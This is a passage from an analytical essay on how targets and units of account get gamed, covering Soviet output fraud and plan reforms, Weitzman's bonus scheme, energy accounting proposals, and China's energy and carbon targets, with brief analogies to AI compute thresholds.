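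Official records overstated the improvement. In 2004–05 they had 96 per cent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey remembered leaving that quickly. The survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients did notice an improvement, though a smaller one than the records suggest. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported gain was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. I expect that most targets with large rewards attached can improve what they are meant to improve and still make the records of that improvement unreliable.

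### Reporting output that did not exist

Most Soviet output figures came from people whose superiors judged them by those figures. Grossman (1960), in *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System*, considers this perhaps the system's greatest defect, though strict penalties and checks limited the damage. Factories also had to report so much, so quickly, that they made errors, and skilled managers could hide distortions among them.

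Russians called invented output *pripiski*, or "add-ons". A customer waiting for goods would usually notice if they didn't exist, so most serious frauds needed the customer's help. In August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its monthly plan, although it did not finish the work until 15 September. It ended September 44 per cent short of that month's plan and again reported success. The regional party knew and helped to cover for the factory. The fraud was probably exposed because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew the truth, began to grumble.

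Harrison describes a scheme in Ukraine in which no goods changed hands. In November 1960 the farms of one district were short of potatoes, so the state buying office gave them receipts for 2,000 tons at 340 roubles a ton, for delivery in the spring. The farms had no potatoes in the spring either, and under the agreement they bought back the missing crop at the retail price of 700 roubles a ton. The farms lost 720,000 roubles, but they and the buying office had both met their plans.

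The best-known case began with Khrushchev's 1958 campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965. National deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief in Ryazan province near Moscow, made ambitious promises, which Khrushchev endorsed in public. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted future deliveries as present ones, and some meat more than once as it circulated between provinces. One province could fill a gap by buying its neighbours' meat, but other provinces had made similar promises and could not all do this at once. By October 1960 Ryazan's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. The scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, and that May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting.

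The new law did not end the practice. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Uzbekistan reported more cotton than was harvested, and Moscow paid for it. Investigators later estimated the excess at roughly a million tons a year, out of a reported harvest of around six million. Staff at textile mills elsewhere took bribes to sign for cotton that never arrived.

In each of these cases the buyer would normally have checked the seller's figures, but this outside check failed because the buyer gained from the lie. A compute rule that relies on a cloud company to confirm its customer's figures could fail for the same reason, if the company is afraid of losing the customer.

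Former Soviet officials told Western researchers that small deceptions were everywhere and large ones were rare because they were dangerous. Harrison tested this against party and court archives. For 1943 to 1962, the central party investigators' files contain only 88 substantiated cases, in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. These frauds were large, averaging 22 per cent of the plan in the cases with a recorded figure. Harrison infers that minor frauds outnumbered the recorded ones by at least a hundred to one. That estimate is shaky because it borrows the ratio of minor to serious cheating from surveys of scientists, but it is consistent with the officials' accounts.

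The archives are more damaging to Nove's "law of equal cheating", the assumption that managers cheated about equally every year. Nove had argued that the statistics would then overstate the level of Soviet output but its growth rate would be roughly right. Harrison's cases, however, peaked during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. The average case was also larger in years with more cases, which suggests that cheating itself increased and not just the effort to catch it. The highest peak came during Khrushchev's meat campaign, so the figures were probably least reliable when leaders were pressing hardest for results.

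### Changing what the plan counted

The 1965 reform replaced gross output with sales as the main measure of a plant's success, so only goods that a customer had accepted would count. Profit also became more important, and plants paid bonuses out of it. The government halved the number of products for which it set physical targets.

Profits at the plants that switched in 1966 rose by almost 25 per cent that year. In an early Soviet assessment, *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, Fedorenko (1967) warned against reading much into this, because officials had switched the best plants first. Plants were also making easy, one-time gains by selling off surplus stocks. Under the new rules, the bonus fund was a percentage of the wage bill, so a manager who shed unneeded workers could end up with a smaller fund. Planners in Moscow still fixed the prices of hundreds of thousands of products, so a profitable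 product was not necessarily a useful one.

Buyers still had little power when targets counted sales. A buyer that rejected poor goods might get no replacement and would offend a supplier it needed, so buyers accepted what they were sent. Kushnirsky reports that managers began to favour products with expensive materials and bought-in parts, because those costs counted towards sales. Energy producers pressed customers to use more power and gas near the end of the year, when they risked missing their sales targets. The government dropped the sales target for the power and gas industries in 1974–75, after the world energy crisis made the waste harder to ignore.

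Measures in roubles also made it easier to meet the plan on paper. The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) found that, by official figures, Soviet industry missed its annual growth target in only four of the twenty years from 1960 to 1979. In the same period, output of nine key products fell short of plan more than 46 per cent of the time. In 1977 industry officially grew by 5.7 per cent against a plan of 5.6, although more than two-thirds of the products with published figures missed their targets. The CIA's main explanation was hidden inflation. A plant could bring out a slightly different machine at a much higher price, and statisticians would record the increase as growth. Double counting also inflated the figures, because they included the value of coking coal in the output of the mines, again in the price of steel, and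 again in whatever industry made from the steel.

In 1979 the government turned to net output, which leaves out the cost of materials. For each product, officials set a standard amount made up of wages, a share of managers' salaries and a normal profit. A plant no longer gained by using costly steel, but it could gain by choosing products that required a lot of labour. Kushnirsky describes a regular cycle in which planners introduced a measure as a remedy, its faults became obvious, specialists wrote memos about them for a few years, and another measure replaced it. Physical controls also came back. The number of products the centre allotted fell from about 4,000 in 1963–64 to about 2,700 at the end of the decade, but by 1981 it had returned to about 4,000.

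### Paying for an honest forecast

Another reform, which began in 1971, tried to stop managers from understating what their plants could produce in order to get an easy target. It let the plant choose its own target and paid more for an ambitious one. The American economist Martin Weitzman analysed it in 1976. In the notation of Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, planners first announce a tentative target ȳ and a tentative bonus B̄. The plant then picks its own target ŷ, which sets a planned bonus B̂:

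B̂ = B̄ + β(ŷ − ȳ)

When the year ends and the plant has produced y, it receives:

B = B̂ + α(y − ŷ) if output meets or exceeds its chosen target

B = B̂ − γ(ŷ − y) if output falls short

A plant earns β for each ton it promised in advance but only α for each extra ton, and it loses γ for each ton of shortfall. These rates must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. Soviet instructions set α at least 30 per cent below β, and γ at least 30 per cent above β.

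Suppose the tentative target is 100 tons with a bonus of 1,000 roubles, and the rates are 7, 10 and 13 roubles a ton. The manager knows the plant will make 120 tons.

| Target the manager chooses | Planned bonus | Adjustment | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 t | 1,000 | +140 | 1,140 |
| 110 t | 1,100 | +70 | 1,170 |
| 120 t | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 130 t | 1,300 | −130 | 1,170 |
| 140 t | 1,400 | −260 | 1,140 |

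A manager earns the most by forecasting honestly. Each additional ton in the forecast earns 3 roubles (β − α) up to the true figure and loses 3 roubles (γ − β) beyond it.

If the manager is unsure how much the plant will make, the best target is one the plant will meet with probability (γ − β)/(γ − α). With these rates that is one half, so the manager should report the middle of the likely range. Planners who badly need reliable deliveries can raise the penalty for shortfalls. If the penalty is 22 roubles a ton, the manager does best with a target the plant has an 80 per cent chance of meeting.

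The scheme doesn't change how output is measured, so it does nothing about the mix of products. The nail plant could honestly forecast 220 tons of large nails.

The bonus scheme also works fully only if managers ignore the future. Suppose that making an extra 20 tons a year takes effort that the manager values at 8 roubles a ton, or 160 roubles. In a single year the effort is worthwhile, because the higher target adds 200 roubles to the bonus. But if the planners use each year's output as the next year's tentative target and keep the basic bonus at 1,000 roubles, a plant that makes 120 tons every year earns 1,200 roubles in the first year and only 1,000 in each later year. Over five years the manager gets the extra 200 roubles once but makes the extra effort five times, and ends up 600 roubles worse off than by staying at 100 tons. If the manager instead cuts output back to 100 tons in the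 second year, that year's bonus falls to 800 roubles, which cancels the first year's gain. The manager therefore does best by hiding the plant's capacity until the last year before leaving the job.

Weitzman knew about this weakness and thought the new system reduced it, since planners were supposed to fix the tentative targets and rates for five years at a time. He later modelled the problem in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), in which a plant weighs a higher reward today against a harder target tomorrow. Bhaskar (2014) notes that the problem also arises in capitalist firms.

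A planner could remove the ratchet by promising never to use what a plant reveals about its capacity. The promise is hard to believe, because once planners know that a plant can make 120 tons, leaving its target at 100 means paying it extra for output they could demand. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who cannot make such a promise. The model has two years and a firm that may be efficient or inefficient, which only the firm knows. An efficient firm can give up some bonus in the first year by producing as little as an inefficient one, in order to face easier terms in the second. It does so whenever the later gain exceeds the lost bonus. The planner can usually discourage this by paying a higher rate in the first year, so that the firm loses more by underproducing, but then the planner pays more than it would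 need to if the plan covered only a single year.

A compute threshold written into law has no such feedback, because one large training run does not lower the threshold for the developer's next one. The feedback would appear if a regulator tightened a developer's individual limits whenever tests showed that its models had become more capable.

Soviet planners could not easily make believable promises. They adjusted plans during the year, and Kushnirsky reports that plants' bonus rates for meeting the same target varied substantially over time. Managers who had seen such frequent changes had good reason to hide some capacity.

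## Energy as a unit of account

Soviet planners counted goods in tons, metres and pieces, and could add these counts together only at prices they had fixed themselves. Almost everything takes energy to make, so some scientists and engineers wanted to add goods up in units of energy instead. No country has run its economy this way, so the evidence is mostly argument. Some evidence also comes from a short period in the 1970s when American law required an energy agency to consider energy yields and the agency made little use of them.

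### Neurath's economy in kind

The Viennese philosopher and economist Otto Neurath proposed an economy without money, a plan Mises attacked, but he did not propose an energy unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, the plan grew out of studies of the Balkan Wars and the First World War. Neurath saw a war economy as an economy in kind, one that reckons in the goods themselves, not money, and proposed ways to run a peacetime economy on the same lines.

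Neurath admired a 1912 book by the engineer Josef Popper-Lynkeus, who had worked out how much labour and material it would take to give everyone in Germany food, clothing, housing and health care. He calculated that it would require 12 years of service from each man and seven from each woman, at 35 hours a week. In 1919 Neurath telegraphed Popper-Lynkeus from Munich that the revolutionary council there would carry out this programme, but the council fell within weeks.

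According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Otto Neurath*, Neurath rejected every universal unit of calculation, including any single scale that might replace money. He thought welfare had many parts that no formula could reduce to one. One of his examples was whether to save coal by making people work harder. The answer depends on how much power we expect to get from rivers and the sun, and on how much we care if later generations freeze. An energy total can't settle either question.

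Greenwood (2006), in *Commensurability and beyond*, finds this reply to Mises unsatisfactory, as Mises had allowed that people value some things without reference to money. Neurath refused to look outside the market for the common unit that Mises thought planners lacked. This criticism seems right, because a parliament could compare three national plans by judgement but could not also decide which alloy should go into each pump.

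### Technocracy's energy certificates

Natural scientists were keener on a single unit. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald argued that civilisation advances as people use more energy and waste less of it. The sociologist Max Weber answered in 1909 that weaving cloth by machine takes more energy than weaving it by hand, once the coal is counted, yet nobody doubts that the machine is progress. Steam engines of that time turned as little as 5 per cent of the energy in their fuel into work, while human muscle manages about 20 per cent. Steam-powered weaving still replaced hand weaving because coal was cheap compared with weavers' time.

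In the United States, the idea became a political movement that called itself Technocracy. Temple (1944), a hostile Marxist critic, traces the movement to the Technical Alliance, a small group of economists and technicians that formed around Howard Scott in 1919. Technocracy was a craze in the winter of 1932–33 and faded as the New Deal began. Scott's organisation, Technocracy Inc., wanted engineers to run North America and energy certificates to replace money.

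*The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938) describes how the certificates would work. Engineers would measure all the energy the continent used over a full production cycle, which Fezer put at 14 or 15 months. They would subtract the energy needed to run, repair and expand industry and to provide common services such as local transport, public health and basic housing. Every adult over 25 would get an equal share of the rest, whatever work they did, and younger people would get a maintenance allowance.

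Each good would cost the energy used to make it. In Fezer's example, a customer with 13,090 units makes a purchase that costs 23, and a machine prints the remaining 13,067 on the next certificate. The machine also records the time, the place and the details of the purchase, such as the width and style of a pair of men's shoes. Planners would know almost at once what people were consuming and could adjust production. Fezer mentions, apparently as a benefit, that the authorities could trace a person's movements across the continent by their purchases.

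Nobody could save, lend or give away the units, and they would expire at the end of the cycle. This keeps total claims in line with the total energy available for consumer goods, but it doesn't match demand to supply for each good. Suppose people want five million pairs of shoes and there is leather for only four million. Making a pair still takes the same energy, so the price doesn't rise, and a million pairs' worth of demand goes unmet. The machines then record four million sales, just as they would if people had wanted only four million pairs.

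Fezer answered that there would be plenty of everything. The pamphlet says the certificate does not suit a society living under scarcity, which is when a unit of account matters most. Frederick Soddy, the Nobel-winning chemist whose economic writings the technocrats recommended, also spoke against the certificates in 1933.

### Net energy and the law of 1974

Energy accounting came back after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, in a more modest form. Net energy analysis asks how much energy a source delivers after subtracting the energy that people spend on finding, extracting, processing and transporting it. Analysts usually report a ratio:

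R = energy delivered ÷ energy invested

The share of delivered energy left for other uses is then 1 − 1/R. This is 95 per cent at a ratio of 20, 80 per cent at 5, and 50 per cent at 2. If the ratio is below 1, the source uses more energy than it supplies.

The Federal Nonnuclear Energy Research and Development Act, which became law on 31 December 1974, required the new Energy Research and Development Administration to ensure that the potential for net energy was "analyzed and considered in evaluating proposals". The Act set no minimum ratio, so officials could still fund a project with a poor result.

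Canfield (1977), in *Net Energy Analysis*, reported on the results for the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. One office at the energy agency had budgeted $672,000 for studies over about two years, but only the fossil fuel divisions used the method to choose what to work on. They said they kept only processes with a positive net yield, but also that every analysis had found a positive yield, so the test may never have stopped a project. Solar officials did not trust the studies and set priorities by factors such as market readiness and social impact. The conservation divisions scored proposals on cost, technical risk and energy savings, but not on net energy.

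Their distrust was reasonable. Canfield compares two studies that used different methods and counted different things:

| Technology | Ratio in study A | Ratio in study B |
|---|---|---|
| Oil shale | 25.6 | below 1 |
| Geothermal power | 7.7 | 57.0 |
| Nuclear fission | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Solar electric | 4.2 | below 1 |

Oil shale is the best of these four technologies in study A and a net loss in study B. An official ranking the four could have defended almost any order.

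### Equal joules, unequal costs

A made-up example shows why an energy account can miss what matters and why its totals vary so much. Suppose a factory can make the same batch of steel tanks in two ways. Process A presses the tanks from plate with heavy machinery and takes 100 hours of skilled welding. Process B joins parts bought from suppliers and takes 400 hours. Process B uses less energy in the factory, but its parts take more energy to make.

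| What the account includes | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used in the factory | 800 GJ | 700 GJ |
| The same, plus energy used to make the steel and parts | 1,000 GJ | 1,000 GJ |
| The same, plus energy for the welders' food, homes and travel | 1,050 GJ | 1,200 GJ |

Counting the factory and its materials, both processes use 1,000 gigajoules, so they rank equal. But process B takes 300 more hours of welding, and if welders are scarce, that leaves fewer hours for building ships or bridges. If energy costs $10 a gigajoule and welders $60 an hour, process A costs $16,000 and process B $34,000. If a shipyard opens nearby and welders' wages double, the gap grows from $18,000 to $36,000, but the energy totals don't change.

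Scarce metals pose the same problem. In an energy account, a kilogram of platinum counts as the energy it took to mine and refine, whether or not a hospital is waiting for it.

Hayek had made this objection decades earlier in *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, where he criticized "social energetics", the habit among scientists such as Ostwald and Soddy of treating useful things as interchangeable amounts of energy. He saw no special merit in saving one scarce thing at the expense of others. Engineers who wanted the greatest technical efficiency were, in effect, often choosing what would be best if capital were unlimited. A builder can nearly always save a few more joules by adding another layer of insulation, but stops when the money would do more good elsewhere.

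The table also shows the boundary problem, which many practitioners told Canfield was the hardest part of the work. Process B wins if the account stops at the factory gate, ties if it includes materials, and loses if it includes the welders' lives. All three totals are arithmetically correct. Real studies also drew the boundary in different places. Some stopped at the point where energy goes out to consumers in bulk, some added the fuel left in the ground, and some included workers' journeys or the building of new towns in remote places.

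The widest boundary makes process B look worse, but it doesn't solve the welder problem. It adds half a gigajoule for every hour of work, and would add the same amount if half the country's welders were unemployed. Critics also objected that this kind of account counts some energy twice, since heating workers' homes is both an input to making tanks and part of what the economy is for.

The energy attributed to a product also depends on the method used to calculate it. Process analysis lists the physical inputs to each step and estimates the energy in each one. Input-output analysis starts from the dollars that industries pay one another and converts them into energy at an average rate for each industry. It includes energy used much further back in the supply chain, but it relies on prices, which energy accounting was supposed to avoid.

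### Emergy

The American ecologist Howard Odum drew the boundary widest of all. Odum's measure, later named emergy, counts all the energy of one kind, usually sunlight, that went directly or indirectly into making something. It also deals with a real weakness of simple energy totals, which is that a joule of electricity can do far more than a joule of lukewarm water. Odum gave each form of energy a weight:

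emergy = (joules of each input × sunlight needed per joule of that input), added over all inputs

By Odum's estimates, a joule of coal embodies very roughly 40,000 joules of sunlight, and a joule of electricity about four times as much. Resilience's *Energy, ecology, and economics revisited* explains that the emergy yield ratio compares what a source yields with the purchased goods and services used to produce it, and counts human labour and nature's contributions as well as fuel. If a company strip-mines a grassland, for instance, this kind of accounting counts the loss of the grass's air and water purification against the mine.

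Ordinary business accounts leave such losses out, so counting them is a useful correction. But the weights measure what went into a thing, not how useful or scarce it is. A badly designed pump can embody as much sunlight as a good one. Labour is also hard to measure this way. Emergy analysts commonly estimate it by multiplying wages by an average amount of emergy per dollar, which makes the results depend on prices again.

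### The economists' case and the replies

Some economists thought net energy analysis revived an old mistake. Berndt (1982), in *From technocracy to net energy analysis*, writes of "recurring energy theories of value". A few energy analysts did hold such a theory. Robert Costanza had found that the dollar value of goods was roughly proportional to the energy embodied in them, and Robert Herendeen had disputed this finding. The two then worked together on American data for 1963, 1967 and 1972. The main remaining objection was that Costanza's handling of the data had produced the pattern. This objection is serious because an analyst who traces energy by following dollars, and treats wages as one more input, will tend to find similar amounts of energy behind each dollar. Costanza and Herendeen (1984), in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy*, concede only part of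 it.

More recently, *Towards an energy theory of value?* (Guay-Boutet, 2024) examined the question with Canadian data for 1961–2022. But even a real correlation across whole industries would not help the tank maker choose between two processes within one industry.

Huettner (1976), in *Net Energy Analysis Theoretical and Methodological Considerations*, concluded that the weights energy analysts assign to things give decision makers little useful information. But Huettner also gave an economic reason for placing a positive value on nature's services even when they are more plentiful than people need, and argued that ordinary economic analysis should include the insights of ecologists and energy analysts.

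Many energy analysts wanted something close to that. The proponents Canfield consulted generally offered net energy as a supplement to economic, social and environmental assessment. They admitted that importing oil looked extremely attractive on energy grounds alone, even though the embargo had shown the risk of depending on it. Some agencies tried the method as a supplement. The US Army's Institute for Water Resources, for which Meyers summarised the research, commissioned a comparison of energy accounting with ordinary cost-benefit analysis for the upper St. Johns River in Florida.

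The proponents' best evidence was that the energy obtained from American crude oil, per unit of energy used to produce it, had fallen to a tenth of its original level in 40 years while the price stayed fairly steady. The price may still have been right. If the ratio fell from 100 to 10, the share of energy left over after production fell only from 99 to 90 per cent, which buyers would barely notice. Another tenfold fall would leave nothing, and a physical count can show that risk when today's price may not.

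Proponents suggested using the ratio in roughly this way, as a warning sign when it keeps falling or comes close to 1. Used like that, it prompts closer study and does not have to measure value, but it still needs a fixed boundary around what it counts. Both of Canfield's studies put nuclear power well above 1, but Tyner (1988) found only a small net yield on optimistic assumptions and a negligible or negative one on less optimistic ones. A rule that left the boundary open would let the analyst decide whether the ratio triggered a closer study. A compute threshold has the same weakness if developers can choose which computing to count.

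## China's energy targets for provinces and firms

For two decades China has used energy counts more narrowly, to set targets for its provinces and largest factories. Its five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 aimed to save energy and reduce carbon emissions by cutting energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, by about 20 per cent. Energy intensity had fallen by about 5 per cent a year from 1980 to 2002 but then risen by 5 per cent a year until 2005, according to McNeil, Zheng and colleagues (2011).

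### Dividing the target among provinces

The central government gave each province its own target after what *Target Allocation for China's Provinces* (Ohshita and Price, 2011) calls a rapid assessment. Most provinces had to cut energy intensity by 20 per cent, but the targets ranged from 12 per cent for Hainan and Tibet to 22 per cent for four northern provinces. Progress on energy intensity became an important factor in judging local officials, according to Dialogue Earth. *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China Neither Fair nor Efficient* reports that officials who repeatedly miss a high-priority target can lose money and promotion.

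The government reported a fall of 19.1 per cent and counted it as success. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Achievements of Energy Conservation Targets by Region* (2011) lists results for 30 provinces and regions, all of which met their targets. It gives no result for Xinjiang, which the government examined separately. Ten of the 30 finished within a tenth of a percentage point of their targets, and 23 within half a point. Liaoning and Zhejiang each reported a cut of 20.01 per cent against a target of 20 per cent, and Shanghai, with the same target, reported 20.00.

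Some of this clustering may be innocent, since a province that reaches its target can stop trying. But energy intensity is a ratio of two large, imperfectly measured totals, and it would be hard to control so precisely by honest means, so some officials probably adjusted their figures.

### The power cuts of 2010

By the end of 2009, China was roughly three-quarters of the way to its energy-intensity target. Then the government's huge spending on construction, meant to ward off the global downturn, raised demand for steel and cement and set back progress on energy intensity. Beijing told the provinces to catch up by the end of 2010, and many local governments did so by cutting off electricity.

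One county in Hebei province, Anping, switched off the power for 22 hours out of every 72, and households and public offices lost it as well as factories, according to Watts's *Chinese County Resorts to Blackouts in Pursuit of Energy Efficiency*. At least two hospitals and a set of traffic lights lost power. After a media outcry, the county dropped the plan and apologised. Energy Daily's *China grapples with diesel shortage* (2010) reports that electricity in the city of Wenzhou was scheduled to be on for one day and then off for two to four.

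Cutting off power to homes made some sense under this target. A family's fridge uses energy but adds almost nothing to GDP, so switching it off lowers energy use per unit of GDP.

Factories bought diesel generators. The Economic Observer's *Power Cuts Trigger Diesel Shortage in Parts of China* (2010) cites research by the oil company Sinopec that found orders and sales at a few leading generator makers tripled between September and October. About 2,000 private filling stations in southern China closed for lack of diesel, although as late as August the two big state oil companies had been producing more diesel than the country needed.

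Radio Free Asia's *China Fights Fuel Crunch* points out that diesel generators are far less efficient than power stations. Factories that switched to them therefore probably used more energy to make the same goods. Counting all the diesel would have hurt officials' results, but analysts doubted that the statistics would capture the full effect. If they didn't, a province's reported efficiency could improve even though its actual efficiency had fallen.

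### Targets and coal in 2021

By 2021 each province had two energy targets: a cap on its total use and a required fall in energy intensity. That autumn at least 21 provinces and local governments rationed power, according to CCAS, an Indian research group. These targets were one cause. Nine provinces cut power more aggressively after the national planning agency criticised them in August for letting their energy intensity rise.

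The other cause was a shortage of affordable coal. When coal prices rise and the government limits what power stations can charge, a station can lose money on every unit it generates, so it has a reason to generate less. This had happened before, when energy targets played no part. Shine's *Power shortage boosts diesel* reports that about 20 provinces and regions rationed electricity in 2011 after some stations cut output or shut down for this reason.

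Blackouts in December 2020 suggest that timing can help distinguish power cuts made to meet targets from those caused by a lack of supply. Zhejiang was restricting power to meet its year-end targets, while Hunan and Inner Mongolia could not generate enough. *China suffers worst power blackouts in a decade* cites a securities firm's forecast that Zhejiang's shortage would ease in January, after the deadline, but that the shortages in Hunan and Inner Mongolia would not ease soon.

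The causes overlapped in 2021, so it is harder to say how much each contributed. CCAS names seven of the provinces that rationed power, and only one of them, Guangdong, was among the nine that the planning agency had criticised. But another ten provinces had missed their progress targets, so the targets may still have played a wider role. The targets explain some of the deliberate cuts, but coal probably explains more of the overall shortage.

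### The thousand largest energy users

The central government also regulated large firms directly. Its Top 1,000 programme, announced in April 2006, covered 1,008 firms in nine industries, including steel, chemicals and electric power. Each had used more than 180,000 tons of coal equivalent in 2004. (A ton of coal equivalent is the energy in a ton of standard coal, about 29 gigajoules.) Together the firms used 670 million tons, a third of all the energy China consumed.

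The programme's stated aims were to make these firms more efficient and to save 100 million tons of coal equivalent. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed the policy's main architect, officials and companies for *Regulating Conglomerates*, and found that in practice local governments enforced quotas on energy use, because savings were too hard to monitor. Firms above the consumption threshold therefore faced a cap on their energy use.

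Firms could not avoid being listed, because the government chose them by how much energy they had used two years earlier. The list then stayed the same for five years, and if a firm split up, its target carried over to the resulting firms.

Firms still had to report savings, which they calculated like this:

saving = this year's output × (last year's energy per unit − this year's energy per unit)

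Suppose a steelworks makes a million tons of steel one year, using 0.70 tons of coal equivalent per ton, and two million tons the next year, using 0.68. It reports a saving of 40,000 tons of coal equivalent, although its total energy use has risen from 700,000 tons to 1.36 million.

*Herding Cats* (Karplus, Shen and Zhang, 2020) reports that the official evaluation credited the programme with saving about 170 million tons, and that only 15 of the 881 firms assessed in 2010 missed their targets. The researchers divided each firm's reported saving by its target and found a sharp spike just above 100 per cent. A firm's saving depends on both its output and its efficiency, so it would be difficult to hit the target so exactly, and they conclude that firms exaggerated their savings. English ambulance times showed similar bunching.

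In 2011 the government expanded the programme to 16,078 firms and other institutions and strengthened enforcement. The share that failed rose to 9.5 per cent in 2012. It also rose among firms from the original programme, so the newcomers do not fully explain the increase. The Communist Party's Central Party School failed to hand in complete paperwork. Karplus and colleagues take the higher failure rate as a sign of more honest reporting. This is plausible, but the government now published savings only for participants that failed, so the researchers could not repeat the original test in full.

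The two studies describe checks in the first phase differently. Chen and colleagues report annual energy audits by third parties, while Karplus and colleagues say no third party formally verified savings. Both could be right, because an auditor can confirm how much energy a firm used without knowing how much it saved.

### Moving production to affiliates

Many of the listed firms belonged to conglomerates, groups of companies linked by ownership. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether these groups met the quotas by moving production to companies that were not on the list. They combined firm-level data on energy and output, mostly for 2001 to 2010, with registration records that show who owns each company.

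They first compared listed firms with other heavy energy users that the government did not regulate until later. The two groups had followed similar trends before the programme. Afterwards, the listed firms' energy use fell by 13 to 16 per cent relative to the others and their output by 10 to 23 per cent, depending on what the comparison controlled for. Output per unit of energy did not clearly change, so the listed firms had saved energy by making less. One of the main estimates rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, an improvement in that ratio of more than 4 per cent.

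The second comparison was between the listed firms' affiliates and similar companies outside these groups. A listed firm had on average 2.45 affiliates in the same narrow industry, each about 19.3 per cent of its size. After the programme began, the affiliates' output rose by 12.7 per cent relative to the outsiders. As a share of a listed firm's output, the gain was:

2.45 × 19.3% × 12.7% ≈ 6%

The matching estimate of the listed firms' own loss was 14.5 per cent, so their affiliates offset about 41 per cent of it. Affiliates in neighbouring industries, which could not easily make the same products, did not grow, so it is unlikely that the offset arose simply because large groups were doing well at the time.

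Affiliates replaced only part of the lost output, and competitors made up some of the rest. In the regulated industries, output rose by 7 to 8 per cent at companies with no link to a listed firm.

Taken at face value, the listed firms' cuts come to about 100 million tons of coal equivalent a year. Chen and colleagues built a model of the regulated industries to account for the energy that affiliates and competitors used instead. In the model, groups that include a listed firm account for 86 per cent of energy use and cut it by 5.8 per cent, while other firms use about 6.5 per cent more. The net saving is about 4 per cent, or 48 million tons. This figure is less certain than the shift to affiliates because it depends on the model's assumptions, one of which is that firms could not improve their efficiency in the short run.

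In the model, a limit on each conglomerate's total energy use would have saved 10 per cent more energy than the actual programme for the same rise in prices, and regulators could have enforced it with public ownership records. The actual programme was worth its cost only if avoiding a ton of carbon emissions was worth at least $161. That threshold would have been $154 for the conglomerate limit, almost as low as the $153 for a tax on all energy use.

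This is the closest measured case of splitting activity to avoid a threshold, and it is a good argument for AI laws that add up the compute of related companies. But a group can replace a ton of steel from one plant with a ton from another, whereas two half-sized training runs do not produce one large model. The quotas also forced firms to give up sales, which is a much stronger reason to move production than a duty to file reports.

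### What the targets achieved

Energy intensity did fall. Climate Policy Initiative's *Rapid industrialization and urbanization pose challenges for the 12th Five-Year Plan* attributes two-thirds of the fall to technology upgrades and about a quarter to changes in the structure of the economy, and puts the energy saved at 630 million tons of coal equivalent against its baseline. Chen and colleagues also found that efficiency improved substantially in these years, but the improvement was similar at firms inside and outside the Top 1,000 programme. The national effort may well have worked even though the programme added little to efficiency.

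How much the target achieved depends on what would have happened without it. If energy intensity had kept rising by 5 per cent a year, it would have been 28 per cent higher in 2010 than in 2005. If it had instead fallen by 5 per cent a year, as it did before 2002, it would have dropped by 23 per cent, more than China achieved. The quick reversal after 2005 suggests that the target helped, but part of the fall may have been a return to the older trend.

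A country can meet an intensity target while its total energy use rises. Over the five years, China's economy grew by 11.2 per cent a year, while its energy use grew by 6.6 per cent a year, or 38 per cent overall. Total emissions rose by about a third.

### From energy to carbon

An energy target counts a unit of wind power the same as a unit of coal power. This was a small fault while energy use and carbon emissions moved together, but the link weakened as wind and solar power spread.

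Suppose a province uses 100 units of energy, 90 of them from coal, and then builds factories that run on 20 units of new wind power. If GDP grows by 10 per cent, the province's carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of GDP, falls by 9 per cent. But its energy intensity rises by 9 per cent, so its officials miss any target that requires energy intensity to fall.

Li, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *China's Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control*, calculate that Guangxi, in southern China, missed its energy target for 2016 to 2020, although its emissions from energy fell by 2 per cent while those of most provinces rose. By 2020 Guangxi got 26 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources. Liaoning, Ningxia, Xinjiang and Hebei met their energy targets but missed their carbon targets.

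China changed the unit gradually. The national targets for each plan were:

| Plan period | Cut in energy per unit of GDP | Cut in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 20% | none |
| 2011–2015 | 16% | 17% |
| 2016–2020 | 15% | 18% |
| 2021–2025 | 13.5% | 18% |
| 2026–2030 | no binding target | 17% |

In 2024 the government announced that from 2026 it would control carbon emissions instead of energy use. The latest plan dropped the binding energy-intensity goal, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* explains. An industrial park in Guan County, Shandong, is building its own supply of wind and solar power. The provincial broadcaster reported in November 2026 that the change lets the park add projects even if its energy use keeps growing, as long as its emissions stay within the limit.

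The new unit, carbon intensity, is closer to what the government cares about, but total emissions can still grow while it falls. The new plan sets no absolute cap on emissions, although Li and colleagues expect one after emissions peak. Carbon intensity targets are not necessarily easier to meet, either. China cut carbon intensity by only about 12 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to Enerdata, against a target of 18 per cent.

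Carbon is also harder to count than energy. To convert a meter reading into a carbon figure, someone has to decide how the power was generated and who is responsible for the emissions. Guangdong, for instance, imported 28 per cent of its electricity in 2020. When the industry ministry published its own carbon plan in October 2026, Liu Wenqiang of the China Centre for Information Industry Development told the business outlet Yicai that baseline emissions were unclear and accounting methods incomplete. Wei Yiming of the Beijing Institute of Technology told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the boundaries of industrial carbon accounts still needed clarifying.

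The ministry has kept energy as a second measure. By 2030 it wants large industrial firms to cut carbon emissions per unit of value added by at least 17 per cent and energy use per unit of value added by at least 10 per cent. It plans to build the carbon system on the meters, standards and inspectors it already uses for energy.

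## Performance limits in export controls on computers and chips

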